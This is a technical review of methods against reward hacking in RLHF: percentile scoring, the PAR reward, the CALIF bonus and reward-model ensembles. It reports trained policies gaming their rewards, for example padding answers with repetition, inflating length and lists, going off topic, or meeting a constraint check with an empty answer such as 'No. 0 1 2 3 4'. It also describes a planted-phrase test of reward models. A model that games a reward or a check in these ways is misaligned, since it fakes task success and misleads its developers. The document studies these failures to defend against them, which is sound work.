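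Balashankar and colleagues estimated that sampling the reference answers took about 29% of training time. They trained for the equivalent of 80 epochs, but sampling takes the same time however long the run is, so by the same arithmetic it would take up 94% of a two-epoch run.

They also describe an approximation that takes less compute and uses only the median reference score for each prompt. It requires raw scores between 0 and 1 and raises each one to the power that moves the median to 0.5. If the median is 0.8, the power is 3.1 and a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.72.

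Before training, Balashankar and colleagues measured how far the raw scores were from the percentiles, using 100 answers to each of 10 prompts. The average gap was 0.22, and a per-prompt correction reduced it to 0.02. They call the uncorrected reward model miscalibrated, but the gap is not evidence that its preference probabilities or rankings are wrong.

### Fitting the reward to the sampling method

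Balashankar and colleagues developed the method for policies whose users sample several answers and keep one. They show that without this selection, the plain percentile score is the right reward for maximizing win rate under a KL penalty. If users keep the best of four answers, the policy should occasionally write an excellent answer, even if its average answer gets somewhat worse. If an attacker samples many answers and keeps the most harmful one, the policy should above all avoid very bad answers.

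They therefore transform the percentile score $u$ into

$$\Phi_t(u) = \text{sign}(t)\, e^{tu}$$

with a positive $t$ for best-of-n and a negative $t$ for the attacker's worst-of-n. With $t = 10$, moving from the 90th to the 100th percentile earns 55 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th. With $t = -10$, nearly all of the reward is for leaving the bottom fifth. The positive version concentrates the incentive on the highest scores, where Bai and colleagues found their reward models least accurate. It remains bounded, but it is hardly a defense against reward hacking.

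The experiments used PaLM-2 models for the policy and the reward model, with a larger PaLM-2 model as judge. The tasks were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations and the summarization of Reddit posts. With a suitable transformation of the percentile scores, the trained policies beat those from other leading methods by 3 to 8% in win rate after best-of-n or worst-of-n selection. Without a transformation, percentile scores matched the other methods on ordinary win rate and did somewhat better on the two Anthropic datasets. The judge's raw scores were also higher at equal KL divergence, so the improvement extended beyond the score used in training. But the judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward model, so the two may make the same mistakes.

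Balashankar and colleagues also compared percentile scoring, with a transformation applied, to GRPO, which uses the policy in training as its reference point. They gave GRPO 100 samples per prompt and two epochs so that both methods used about the same number of reward model scores. Percentile scoring did better on best-of-4, and the two methods were comparable on ordinary win rate. To keep the conditions equal, they had GRPO draw all its samples from a fixed policy. GRPO normally samples from the policy as it improves, so the result may not carry over to normal use.

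### The planted-phrase test

The most direct evidence appears to be in an appendix by Balashankar and colleagues titled "Calibration Reduces Reward Hacking". They added a phrase to the start of the preferred answers in the reward model's training data: "Sure" in the helpfulness data, and a sentence declining to help in the harmlessness data. At test time they put the phrase on the rejected answers instead, so a reward model that had learned to reward the phrase would tend to score the wrong answer higher. The calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

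This tests the reward model on fixed pairs, with no policy optimizing against it. It is also hard to see how percentile scores could have produced the result. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the program compares them with the same reference answers. If the raw score is 4.1 for the answer with the planted phrase and 2.3 for the better answer, the planted answer's percentile is at least as high as the better answer's. Balashankar and colleagues prove that percentile scores never reverse the order of the raw scores.

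Ties could account for some of the gain. When both answers in a pair outscore all 100 reference answers, both get a score of 1. Suppose the raw scores rank 70 of 100 pairs wrong, and 20 of those pairs become ties. If a tie counts as half correct, accuracy rises from 30% to 40%, even though the reward model hasn't changed. With exact percentiles and no ties, accuracy would stay at 30%.

Another possibility is that the two groups of models were trained differently. Balashankar and colleagues say they used the preference data to train "the uncalibrated and calibrated reward models". If the calibrated model was a separately trained network, the gain could come from its training targets rather than from percentile scoring. A third possibility is that "accuracy" here means something other than ranking the two answers in a pair, such as comparing each score with a fixed threshold. The appendix doesn't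 give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

A policy trained on percentile scores from such a reward model would still learn to begin with "Sure", though it would have little reason to repeat the word. Suppose "Sure" adds three points and the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of one. Adding it would then lift a median answer to the 99.9th percentile, and with 100 reference answers the estimated score would usually be 1. After that, the policy would gain almost nothing by adding "Sure" again or by improving the content.

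### Preference over a reference answer

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use a smoother comparison with the reference policy. Their reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), is

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{sigmoid}\left(r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\right)$$

where the $y_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ are $M$ answers from the reference policy. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each term is the reward model's probability that a person would prefer the new answer to that reference answer. They used ten reference answers by default and found that one worked about as well.

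Suppose three reference answers score −1, 0 and 1. A new answer that scores 1.5 beats them all and gets an estimated percentile of 1, but its PAR reward is 0.79. If it scored 5, its percentile would still be 1, but its PAR reward would rise to 0.99. PAR therefore keeps some incentive to improve beyond the best reference answer, though this incentive shrinks as the lead grows. Against a single reference answer, raising the lead from 0 to 3 points adds 0.45 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds 0.045.

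Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. PPO trains a critic alongside the policy to predict rewards. They say very large rewards make these predictions unstable, which makes the policy updates that depend on them erratic. They support this with an upper bound on the variance of the total reward, but with their discount factor of 0.999 the bound is one million, which is much too loose to be useful. A more relevant limit is that the PAR reward arrives only at the last token and lies between 0 and 1, so its own variance cannot exceed 0.25.

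Unlike a percentile, the PAR reward depends on the scale of the raw scores, so calibrating the reward model's probabilities can change it. Dividing a raw reward by a temperature only changes the effective $\beta$, but dividing the difference inside the sigmoid changes the shape of the reward. If the reward model is overconfident and needs a temperature of 2, the corrected preference probability for a three-point lead falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Raising the lead from 3 to 6 points then adds 0.135, three times as much as before. The corrected probabilities are more accurate on ordinary pairs, but they give the policy a stronger incentive to pursue extreme scores. Fu and colleagues tried steeper sigmoids but did not fit the slope to human labels, and they call how fast the reward should rise an open question.

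### What happened under PPO

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained policy's answers against those of the policy before PPO. The table shows AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rates.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
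| None (before PPO) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Raw score, standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Quality output of ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Averaged weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Raw score, rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
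| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score badly degraded the policy. One such policy, asked for a presentation on chip design in aerospace, wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". Another, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices. ODIN produced the longest answers, although it was designed to remove length bias.

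The failure of clipping shows that a limit on the reward has to stay constant. Clipping set the ceiling at one standard deviation above the running mean, so the ceiling presumably rose with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 points reduced reward hacking.

The strong result for rescaling by the minimum and maximum suggests a simpler explanation for part of PAR's success. This rescaling is linear at any given moment, so it has the same effect as a heavier KL penalty. If the scores span 10 points, the penalty weight of 0.005 used in this experiment acts like a weight of 0.05 on the raw score. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 when training on the raw score lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. The table therefore compares PAR with a raw reward under a very weak penalty, and a well-chosen penalty would have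 narrowed the gap. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which steers a policy during sampling instead of training it, makes a more careful comparison. It includes two of Fu and colleagues' reward schemes as baselines and first sets the strength of the reward to the best value for the raw score before hacking begins.

A longer run gives better evidence that the shape of the reward matters. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the win rates of WARM and min-max rescaling declined, while PAR's stayed high. But they report that PAR has only a limited effect on peak performance, measured by the best checkpoint of each run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so a developer who stops training somewhat late loses less performance.

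### Preference probabilities on a moving policy

Bai and colleagues had hoped to estimate a policy's expected win rate from its reward. Fu and colleagues tested this during policy training. They compared the reward model's average probability that the policy's answers were preferred over reference answers with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed until the preference probability reached about 0.8. Beyond that, the probability kept rising, but the win rate no longer rose reliably with it.

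This tests probability calibration under optimization, which the studies on fixed pairs could not do. It shows that, within a single run, a reward model's probabilities can be informative for moderate improvements and misleading for large ones. The break point, a preference of 0.8, corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points, where PAR's sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. PAR therefore continues to reward gains after the probabilities stop being trustworthy, though less and less as the lead grows.

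### Other models and algorithms

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained four models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as judge. Under PPO with raw scores, the proxy rewards of Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B rose for a time, but then their win rates collapsed, with Gemma's falling to zero. Both models remained stable with PAR, and Llama kept a win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward, so PAR did little for it. Fu and colleagues suspect that earlier training in reasoning had made this model less sensitive to the choice of reward, but they did not test this.

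PAR also had less effect under GRPO, which has no critic. The Llama model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores, but fell only to about 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base ended slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%). Fu and colleagues take the weaker effect as support for their view that PAR helps mainly by stabilizing the critic.

GRPO's normalization of rewards may be just as important. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three answers score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference answer. Their PAR rewards are 0.9933, 0.9975 and 0.9991, which are nearly equal, as intended. After standardization they become −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, while the raw scores would have become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The spread is then almost as wide as it would be without the sigmoid, and the policy again has a strong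 incentive to prefer the most extreme answer.

Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 pairs of answers from the Gemma2-2B run with PAR. They preferred the trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. The similar rates support using an automated judge for that run, but the check did not cover runs that went wrong. DPO did well on the same data, with a final win rate of about 74% for the Llama model. Other papers have since used PAR as a comparison, including *GEOALIGN* (2026), which presents a method for selecting which sampled answers to train on.

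### Programs that check only part of the answer

Reward hacking doesn't require a learned reward model. Many developers now train models to follow instructions by adding a constraint to a request, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and having a program check whether the answer satisfies it. The program makes few mistakes about the constraint but ignores the rest of the answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three LLM judges gave the model's answer to one request 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

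Training on such checks can make the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of public OLMo 3 models, each with one model from before and one from after reinforcement learning that included these checks. In each pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality answers.

They explain what is missing with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and an answer $y$,

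$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The program stands in for the first factor, whether the answer satisfies the constraint. Nothing in the reward stands in for the second, how plausible the answer is as a response to the request alone. Their method, CALIF, adds this using the average log-likelihood per token under the reference policy:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

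Before training, the reference policy writes two answers for each prompt, one with the constraint and one without. The program computes the likelihood of both given only the request. Call these values $\ell_0$ (with the constraint) and $\ell_1$ (without). If $v$ is the share of constraints that a new answer satisfies, its reward is

$$r_{\text{CALIF}}(y) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

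with $\alpha = 0.1$. Suppose $\ell_0 = -1.8$ and $\ell_1 = -1.0$, and three answers satisfy every constraint. An answer with a likelihood of −5 gets a reward of 1, one at −1.4 gets 1.1, and one at −0.6 gets nothing. If $\ell_0$ happens to be larger than $\ell_1$, there is no bonus, and the program's reward counts only up to $\ell_1$.

Like percentile scoring, CALIF compares answers with the reference policy's own. But it compares their likelihoods, which measure how typical an answer is rather than how good it is, and it is not calibration in any of the four senses.

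### Results, and a bonus that the policy gamed

Yoon and colleagues tested CALIF with GRPO on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows averages over five model settings on IFBench, a public test of constraint following. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Program's reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
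| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF achieved about 43% of plain training's improvement in constraint satisfaction, without plain training's loss of quality. Some of plain training's larger gain came from answers that met the constraint but didn't do the task. Asked to define four musical forms in a list with unusual bullet marks, one model listed only the four names with the marks in front. On prompts where the original model had failed the check and the trained model passed it, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points with plain training and 0.28 with CALIF. On three other benchmarks, which use detailed rubrics, CALIF improved 40 of 45 measurements over the original models, compared with 14 for plain training.

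As an alternative, Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly on Qwen3-1.7B, giving a bonus of $\alpha \exp(\ell(y))$ to answers that satisfied at least one constraint. The next table compares this bonus with CALIF and with versions of CALIF that lack one of the two limits.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
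| Program's reward only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the direct bonus, the policy filled its answers with repetition. A phrase becomes easier for a language model to predict after it has appeared a few times, so each repetition raises the average log-likelihood per token. If 100 tokens of real content average −1.5, adding 300 repetitive tokens that average −0.1 raises the answer's average to −0.45. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%, and quality dropped below that of plain training.

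The bonus could never exceed 0.1, and the rise in average likelihood from −1.50 to −0.68 added only about 0.03 to the reward. That was enough to change the policy's behavior, because the bonus always increased with likelihood. Fu and colleagues' first principle, that a reward should be bounded, is evidently not sufficient. CALIF's reward instead falls to zero above $\ell_1$, which makes it one of the few rewards used in actual training that decrease when the measured quantity gets suspiciously high.

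GRPO's standardization helps explain how a bonus of this size can have such an effect. If four of eight answers to a prompt earn 1.1 and the other four earn 1.0, standardization turns these rewards into +1 and −1, and it would do the same if the bonus were 0.001. This would explain why CALIF preserved quality at every bonus Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1. Standardization would also magnify any flaw in the bonus.

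Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a stronger KL penalty, a comparison missing from the benchmark results for PAR. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the program's reward alone with seven penalty weights from 0 to 0.05. At the highest weight, quality returned to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0. CALIF reached 28.8 with slightly higher quality, so a heavier penalty alone does not explain its effect.

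They also compared CALIF with rewards from an LLM judge. Using a stronger Qwen model as the judge led to higher ratings for quality than CALIF on both policies, for example 5.43 against 5.23 for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, partly because the training judge and the evaluation used the same grading instructions. For the Tülu model, CALIF did better on the ten other measures, and it doesn't require running a second model.

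The upper limit is rough because it comes from a single sampled answer. A second answer from the reference policy to the bare request would have an even chance of being more likely than the first, in which case it would get no reward. This is less of a problem because constrained answers are usually less likely than unconstrained ones, and limits based on eight samples gave similar results. CALIF depends more heavily on the assumption that the reference policy already answers the bare request well. A fluent answer that contains a false claim can have an ordinary likelihood, and it earns the full bonus if it satisfies the constraint.

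## Ensembles and penalties for uncertain scores

Percentile scores limit the reward from a very high score, but they don't show which high scores are mistakes. Comparing them with scores from a second reward model might reveal the mistakes. If several reward models score an answer differently, at least one of them must be wrong, so a developer can lower the answer's reward. Researchers call such a group an ensemble and its models members.

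### Turning disagreement into a lower reward

Let $\bar{r}$ be the average of the members' scores for an answer and $s$ their standard deviation. A common rule gives the answer the reward

$$\bar{r} - \lambda s$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement counts. Another rule takes the minimum of the scores. The table shows both for an invented ensemble of five, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalized score | Minimum |
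|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 1.97 | 1.9 |
| B | 3.5, 3.4, 1.0, 3.6, 0.5 | 2.40 | 1.36 | 1.72 | 0.5 |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.00 | 0.06 | 3.97 | 3.9 |

Answer B has a higher mean than A but a lower score after the penalty, because two ensemble members rate it far lower than the other three do. With $\lambda$ under 0.31, B would still win. The spread among the members' scores estimates how noisy each answer's score is, which a single reward model doesn't do. The penalty is a blunter use of this estimate than shrinkage, because it lowers every score, while shrinkage also raises the scores of poorly rated answers.

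Now suppose C is a bad answer that all five members overrate. It loses only 0.03 points and wins easily.

The arbitrary constant in preference-trained scores, harmless in a single reward model, causes trouble here. If one member's scores for some prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', that member always supplies the minimum, and the ensemble amounts to one model. The standard deviation is also large for every answer to that prompt, even if the members agree on which answers are better. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore add a small term to the training loss:

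$$\eta\,\big(r(\text{chosen}) + r(\text{rejected})\big)^2$$

This term pulls the two scores of each training pair towards opposite sides of zero. Scores of 102 and 101 would move to about 0.5 and −0.5, with the same gap between them. *RewardUQ* uses the same term for its ensembles and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

Running five complete reward models on every answer takes a lot of compute, so some developers instead train several small output layers on one shared network. Others use dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network's units on each pass. If dropout stays on during scoring, repeated passes over the same answer give different scores, and their spread serves as an estimate of the uncertainty. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter network with three output layers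 and reports that they countered the decline in gold reward that a single reward model produced under PPO.

### Large reductions in a synthetic test

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with openly available models, using an ensemble of five reward models in each run. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The ensemble members, mostly with 44 million parameters, trained on the same pairs and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to match roughly how often human annotators disagree.

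They compared the plain mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. (Using the variance instead of the standard deviation punishes large disagreements more. Answer B's variance is 1.84, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ it would end at 1.48.)

Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. The plain mean overoptimized when some labels were flipped. All three rules beat the average single reward model in final gold reward, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when some were flipped.

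Under PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less, so a heavier KL penalty was not an adequate replacement for the ensemble.

The variance among members' scores during training also changed as the method requires. It grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean with noisy labels, so the policy was moving towards answers that some members scored too highly. With the variance penalty, it grew by about 20%. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member helped little.

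Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which helped the ensembles because the wrong labels followed no pattern that all the members could learn. Human annotators' mistakes often follow a pattern, such as favoring long or confident answers, and every member trained on their labels is likely to learn it.

### Members that make the same mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human preference data and examined why the ensemble members differ. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which affected both the starting weights and the sample of text each model saw. The researchers then turned each one into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts,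 answering as a helpful assistant (on Anthropic's data) and writing summaries faithful to a news text.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, they ranked 71.4% of summary pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The answers a reward model scored highest also got much lower scores from models with a different pretraining run than from models with the same one. Models that share a pretraining run therefore share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Reinforcement learning made the disagreements larger, especially with a weak KL penalty.

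The researchers built ensembles of five in two ways, from different pretraining runs or from a single run with different fine-tuning seeds, as Coste and colleagues had done. On the summarization task with best-of-n sampling, the largest models achieved these win rates against the unoptimized policy, as judged by a still larger T5 reward model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
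| Mean of five, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Penalizing the spread of the ensemble's scores made little difference. The plain mean was usually the best method or close to it, and the mean minus one standard deviation and the minimum did slightly better only for the smaller models on summarization. Most of the benefit in this study therefore came from averaging, which cancels some errors, rather than from penalizing disagreement.

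In reinforcement learning, using a single reward model often lowered the score given by the larger judging model. Ensembles from one pretraining run also lowered it in many cases, while ensembles from different pretraining runs did so only at the smallest size. But the judging model had learned from the same human comparisons as the ensemble members. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a prompted PaLM-2 model as the judge instead, they found more reward hacking, though ensembles still did better than single models.

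Some specific hacks survived the ensemble. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Policies trained for faithfulness wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong. In each case, the ensemble members all gave higher scores to the changed outputs.

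A simple model separates what averaging and penalties can do. Write each member's score as

$$r_i = V + S + e_i$$

where $V$ is the gold reward, $S$ an error that all members share and $e_i$ an error of member $i$ alone. Averaging reduces the variance of the individual errors in proportion to the number of members but leaves $S$ as it is. In the earlier best-of-16 example, gold reward and noise both had a variance of 1, and the winning answer was worth 1.25 on average. If all the noise is individual, an ensemble of five raises this to 1.61. If half of it is shared, five members reach 1.40, and no number of members gets beyond 1.44. The spread reflects only the $e_i$. It can warn of a shared error only if the members also happen to disagree more where $S$ is large.

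Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates become unreliable under optimization. The estimates are good near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences between members change the verdict, but far from the training data, all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that dropout may fail in the same way.

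### The condition a penalty must meet

The logic of penalties is that of a lower bound. Suppose that for every answer, with scores and gold reward on the same scale,

$$V \ge \bar{r} - \lambda s$$

If the penalized reward for each answer is no higher than its gold reward, a policy's average gold reward is at least its average penalized reward. Training that raises the average penalized reward therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for the average gold reward. This guarantee still holds if the bound fails on some answers, as long as the bound holds on average over the trained policy's answers. But training changes the answers a policy gives, so a bound that holds on average under the reference policy may not hold after training.

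For a penalty to work, the estimated uncertainty must therefore be largest where the score is most wrong, including on answers the policy has not yet produced. A larger $\lambda$ cannot correct for a spread that is small where the score is badly wrong. In the first table, answers A and C have the same standard deviation, so no value of $\lambda$ puts A ahead. A spread that is large on everything unfamiliar is safe but unhelpful, because the policy then gains nothing by producing better answers than it already does.

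### Testing the bounds

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty and measures how well calibrated the resulting bounds are. Each method gives an answer a score and an interval around it. From the intervals of two answers, one can calculate a range for the preference probability:

$$p_{\text{low}} = \text{sigmoid}\big(r_{\text{low}}(A) - r_{\text{high}}(B)\big), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \text{sigmoid}\big(r_{\text{high}}(A) - r_{\text{low}}(B)\big)$$

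If A scores 2.0 with an interval from 1.8 to 2.2, and B scores 1.0 with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the probability that A is preferred to B is 73%, with bounds of 57% and 85%.

The calibration error of the lower bounds resembles the ordinary ECE but counts errors in one direction only. With $p_{\text{low}}(B_m)$ for the average lower bound in bin $B_m$ and $f(B_m)$ for the observed share of preferences there, it is

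$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \max\big(p_{\text{low}}(B_m) - f(B_m),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose the lower bounds in a bin average 57%. If annotators prefer the first answer in 62% of the bin's pairs, the bin adds nothing to the error, but if they prefer it in only 50%, the gap is 7 points. The error for upper bounds instead measures how far the preference rate rises above the average bound. The two errors are equal when every pair is counted in both orders.

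Bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error at all, so the comparison also needs a measure of usefulness. It calls a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. With $a$ for accuracy, $c_r$ for the share of pairs on which the model is confident and right, and $c_w$ for the share on which it is confident and wrong, the ranking score is

$$\frac{c_r}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{c_w}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

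A model that is right on 80% of pairs, confidently right on 50% and confidently wrong on 5% gets 0.46.

The four methods were an ensemble of 20 small output networks on a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight adapters (sets of extra weights that modify the whole network), dropout with 20 passes on a model trained with DPO, and a Bayesian linear output layer. The Bayesian layer keeps a distribution of plausible output weights and calculates the spread of scores directly. It takes little compute because scoring needs one pass through the network.

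The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored lower than the small output networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. Both methods did much better when they started from a network already fine-tuned as a reward model, while the adapters and dropout did better on a general-purpose Qwen3 model. Larger networks brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

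For the two Qwen3 models examined in detail, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01 on RewardBench. This is good calibration on a fixed set of pairs, but it falls short of the condition above in two ways. The measure averages within bins, so bounds that are too wide for some pairs can hide bounds that are too narrow for others. As with ordinary preference probabilities, good calibration on benchmark answers also may not hold under optimization. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning to judge the uncertainty estimates separately from the training algorithm.

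### How large the penalty should be

Coste and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by experiment. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives it instead, and the derivation shows that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are special cases of one formula.

They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$, but pays a charge of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The reward to use in training is the worst that the adversary can achieve:

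$$\tilde{r} = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The adversary's best choice is an exponential tilt, like the ideal policy's, but towards low rewards. When $\beta$ is very large, any change costs too much and $\tilde{r}$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and $\tilde{r}$ becomes the minimum. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to

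$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, though they note that the two play different roles and could differ. With this choice, the ideal policy trained on member $i$ alone would multiply an answer's relative probability by $e^{r_i/\beta}$. For answer B and $\beta = 1$, the five factors are 33, 30, 2.7, 37 and 1.6. If the policy is trained on the average score instead, the factor is their geometric mean, 11. If it is trained on $\tilde{r}$, the factor is their harmonic mean, 4.7, which is below answer A's factor of 7.4.

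The same paper also derives a reward without an adversary, by treating a high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal and taking the usual Bayesian average over the uncertainty. The result is the arithmetic mean of the factors, 21 for answer B, so uncertainty now raises the reward. Caution therefore comes from choosing to guard against the worst case, not from taking uncertainty into account. Reward hacking gives developers good reason to make that choice.

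The size of the penalty depends heavily on whether the scores are normally distributed. The next table compares the exact formula with the normal approximation for answer B, treating its five scores as the whole distribution.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | −6.82 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation is far below 0.5, the lowest score any member gave. At 0.01, the weight Coste and colleagues used for their KL penalty, it would be about −90. Hahami and colleagues point out that the approximation penalizes too heavily, but still recommend it as the default for small ensembles because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. A developer who follows this recommendation with a weak KL penalty would probably have to separate the two uses of $\beta$ again.

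Five scores are also too few to estimate the variance well. For normally distributed scores, the estimate's relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71% for $K = 5$. Optimization can exploit this error because the answers with the highest penalized scores will include some on which five flawed members happen to agree.

The derivation assumes that the variance is calibrated, meaning that it matches how far the score may be from the truth. If the ensemble members' standard deviation is consistently half what it should be, the variance is a quarter of what it should be, and a developer who tunes $\lambda$ can compensate by making it four times as large. Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuned values have been hiding miscalibration in this way, which a value fixed by theory cannot do. To improve calibration, they suggest training on graded preferences, because ordinary labels record a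 51% preference and a 99% preference identically. They ran no experiments, so it is still unknown whether the derived penalty works better than a tuned one.

### Equally good answers with different scores

Uncertainty estimates can also show which score differences to ignore. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that many reward models are oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good answers, and that policies learn to exploit these differences.

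One example is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, so their names are equally good answers, but a Skywork reward model gives Hsieh −8.2 and Strýcová −1.7. Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, gets −1.3. Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, get −15.4 and −19.3. Farah's score is lower than the −18.8 given to Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year.

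Standard accuracy tests mostly use pairs in which one answer is better, so they barely detect this problem. The best reward models agree with the labels on 94% of RewardBench and 84% of its successor. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure discriminative ability, the share of unequal pairs in which the better answer scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance, and specificity, the share of equal pairs whose scores differ by no more than that tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model has a discriminative ability of 83% on the Wimbledon answers but a specificity of only 25%.

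GRPO turns such differences into a training signal. If the policy samples the four correct answers Djokovic, Strýcová, Hsieh and Cabal, standardizing their scores gives about 0.93, 0.86, −0.27 and −1.52, which trains the policy to avoid Cabal even though there is nothing to improve. Over many prompts, the policy can learn whatever feature drives these differences, such as fame or style.

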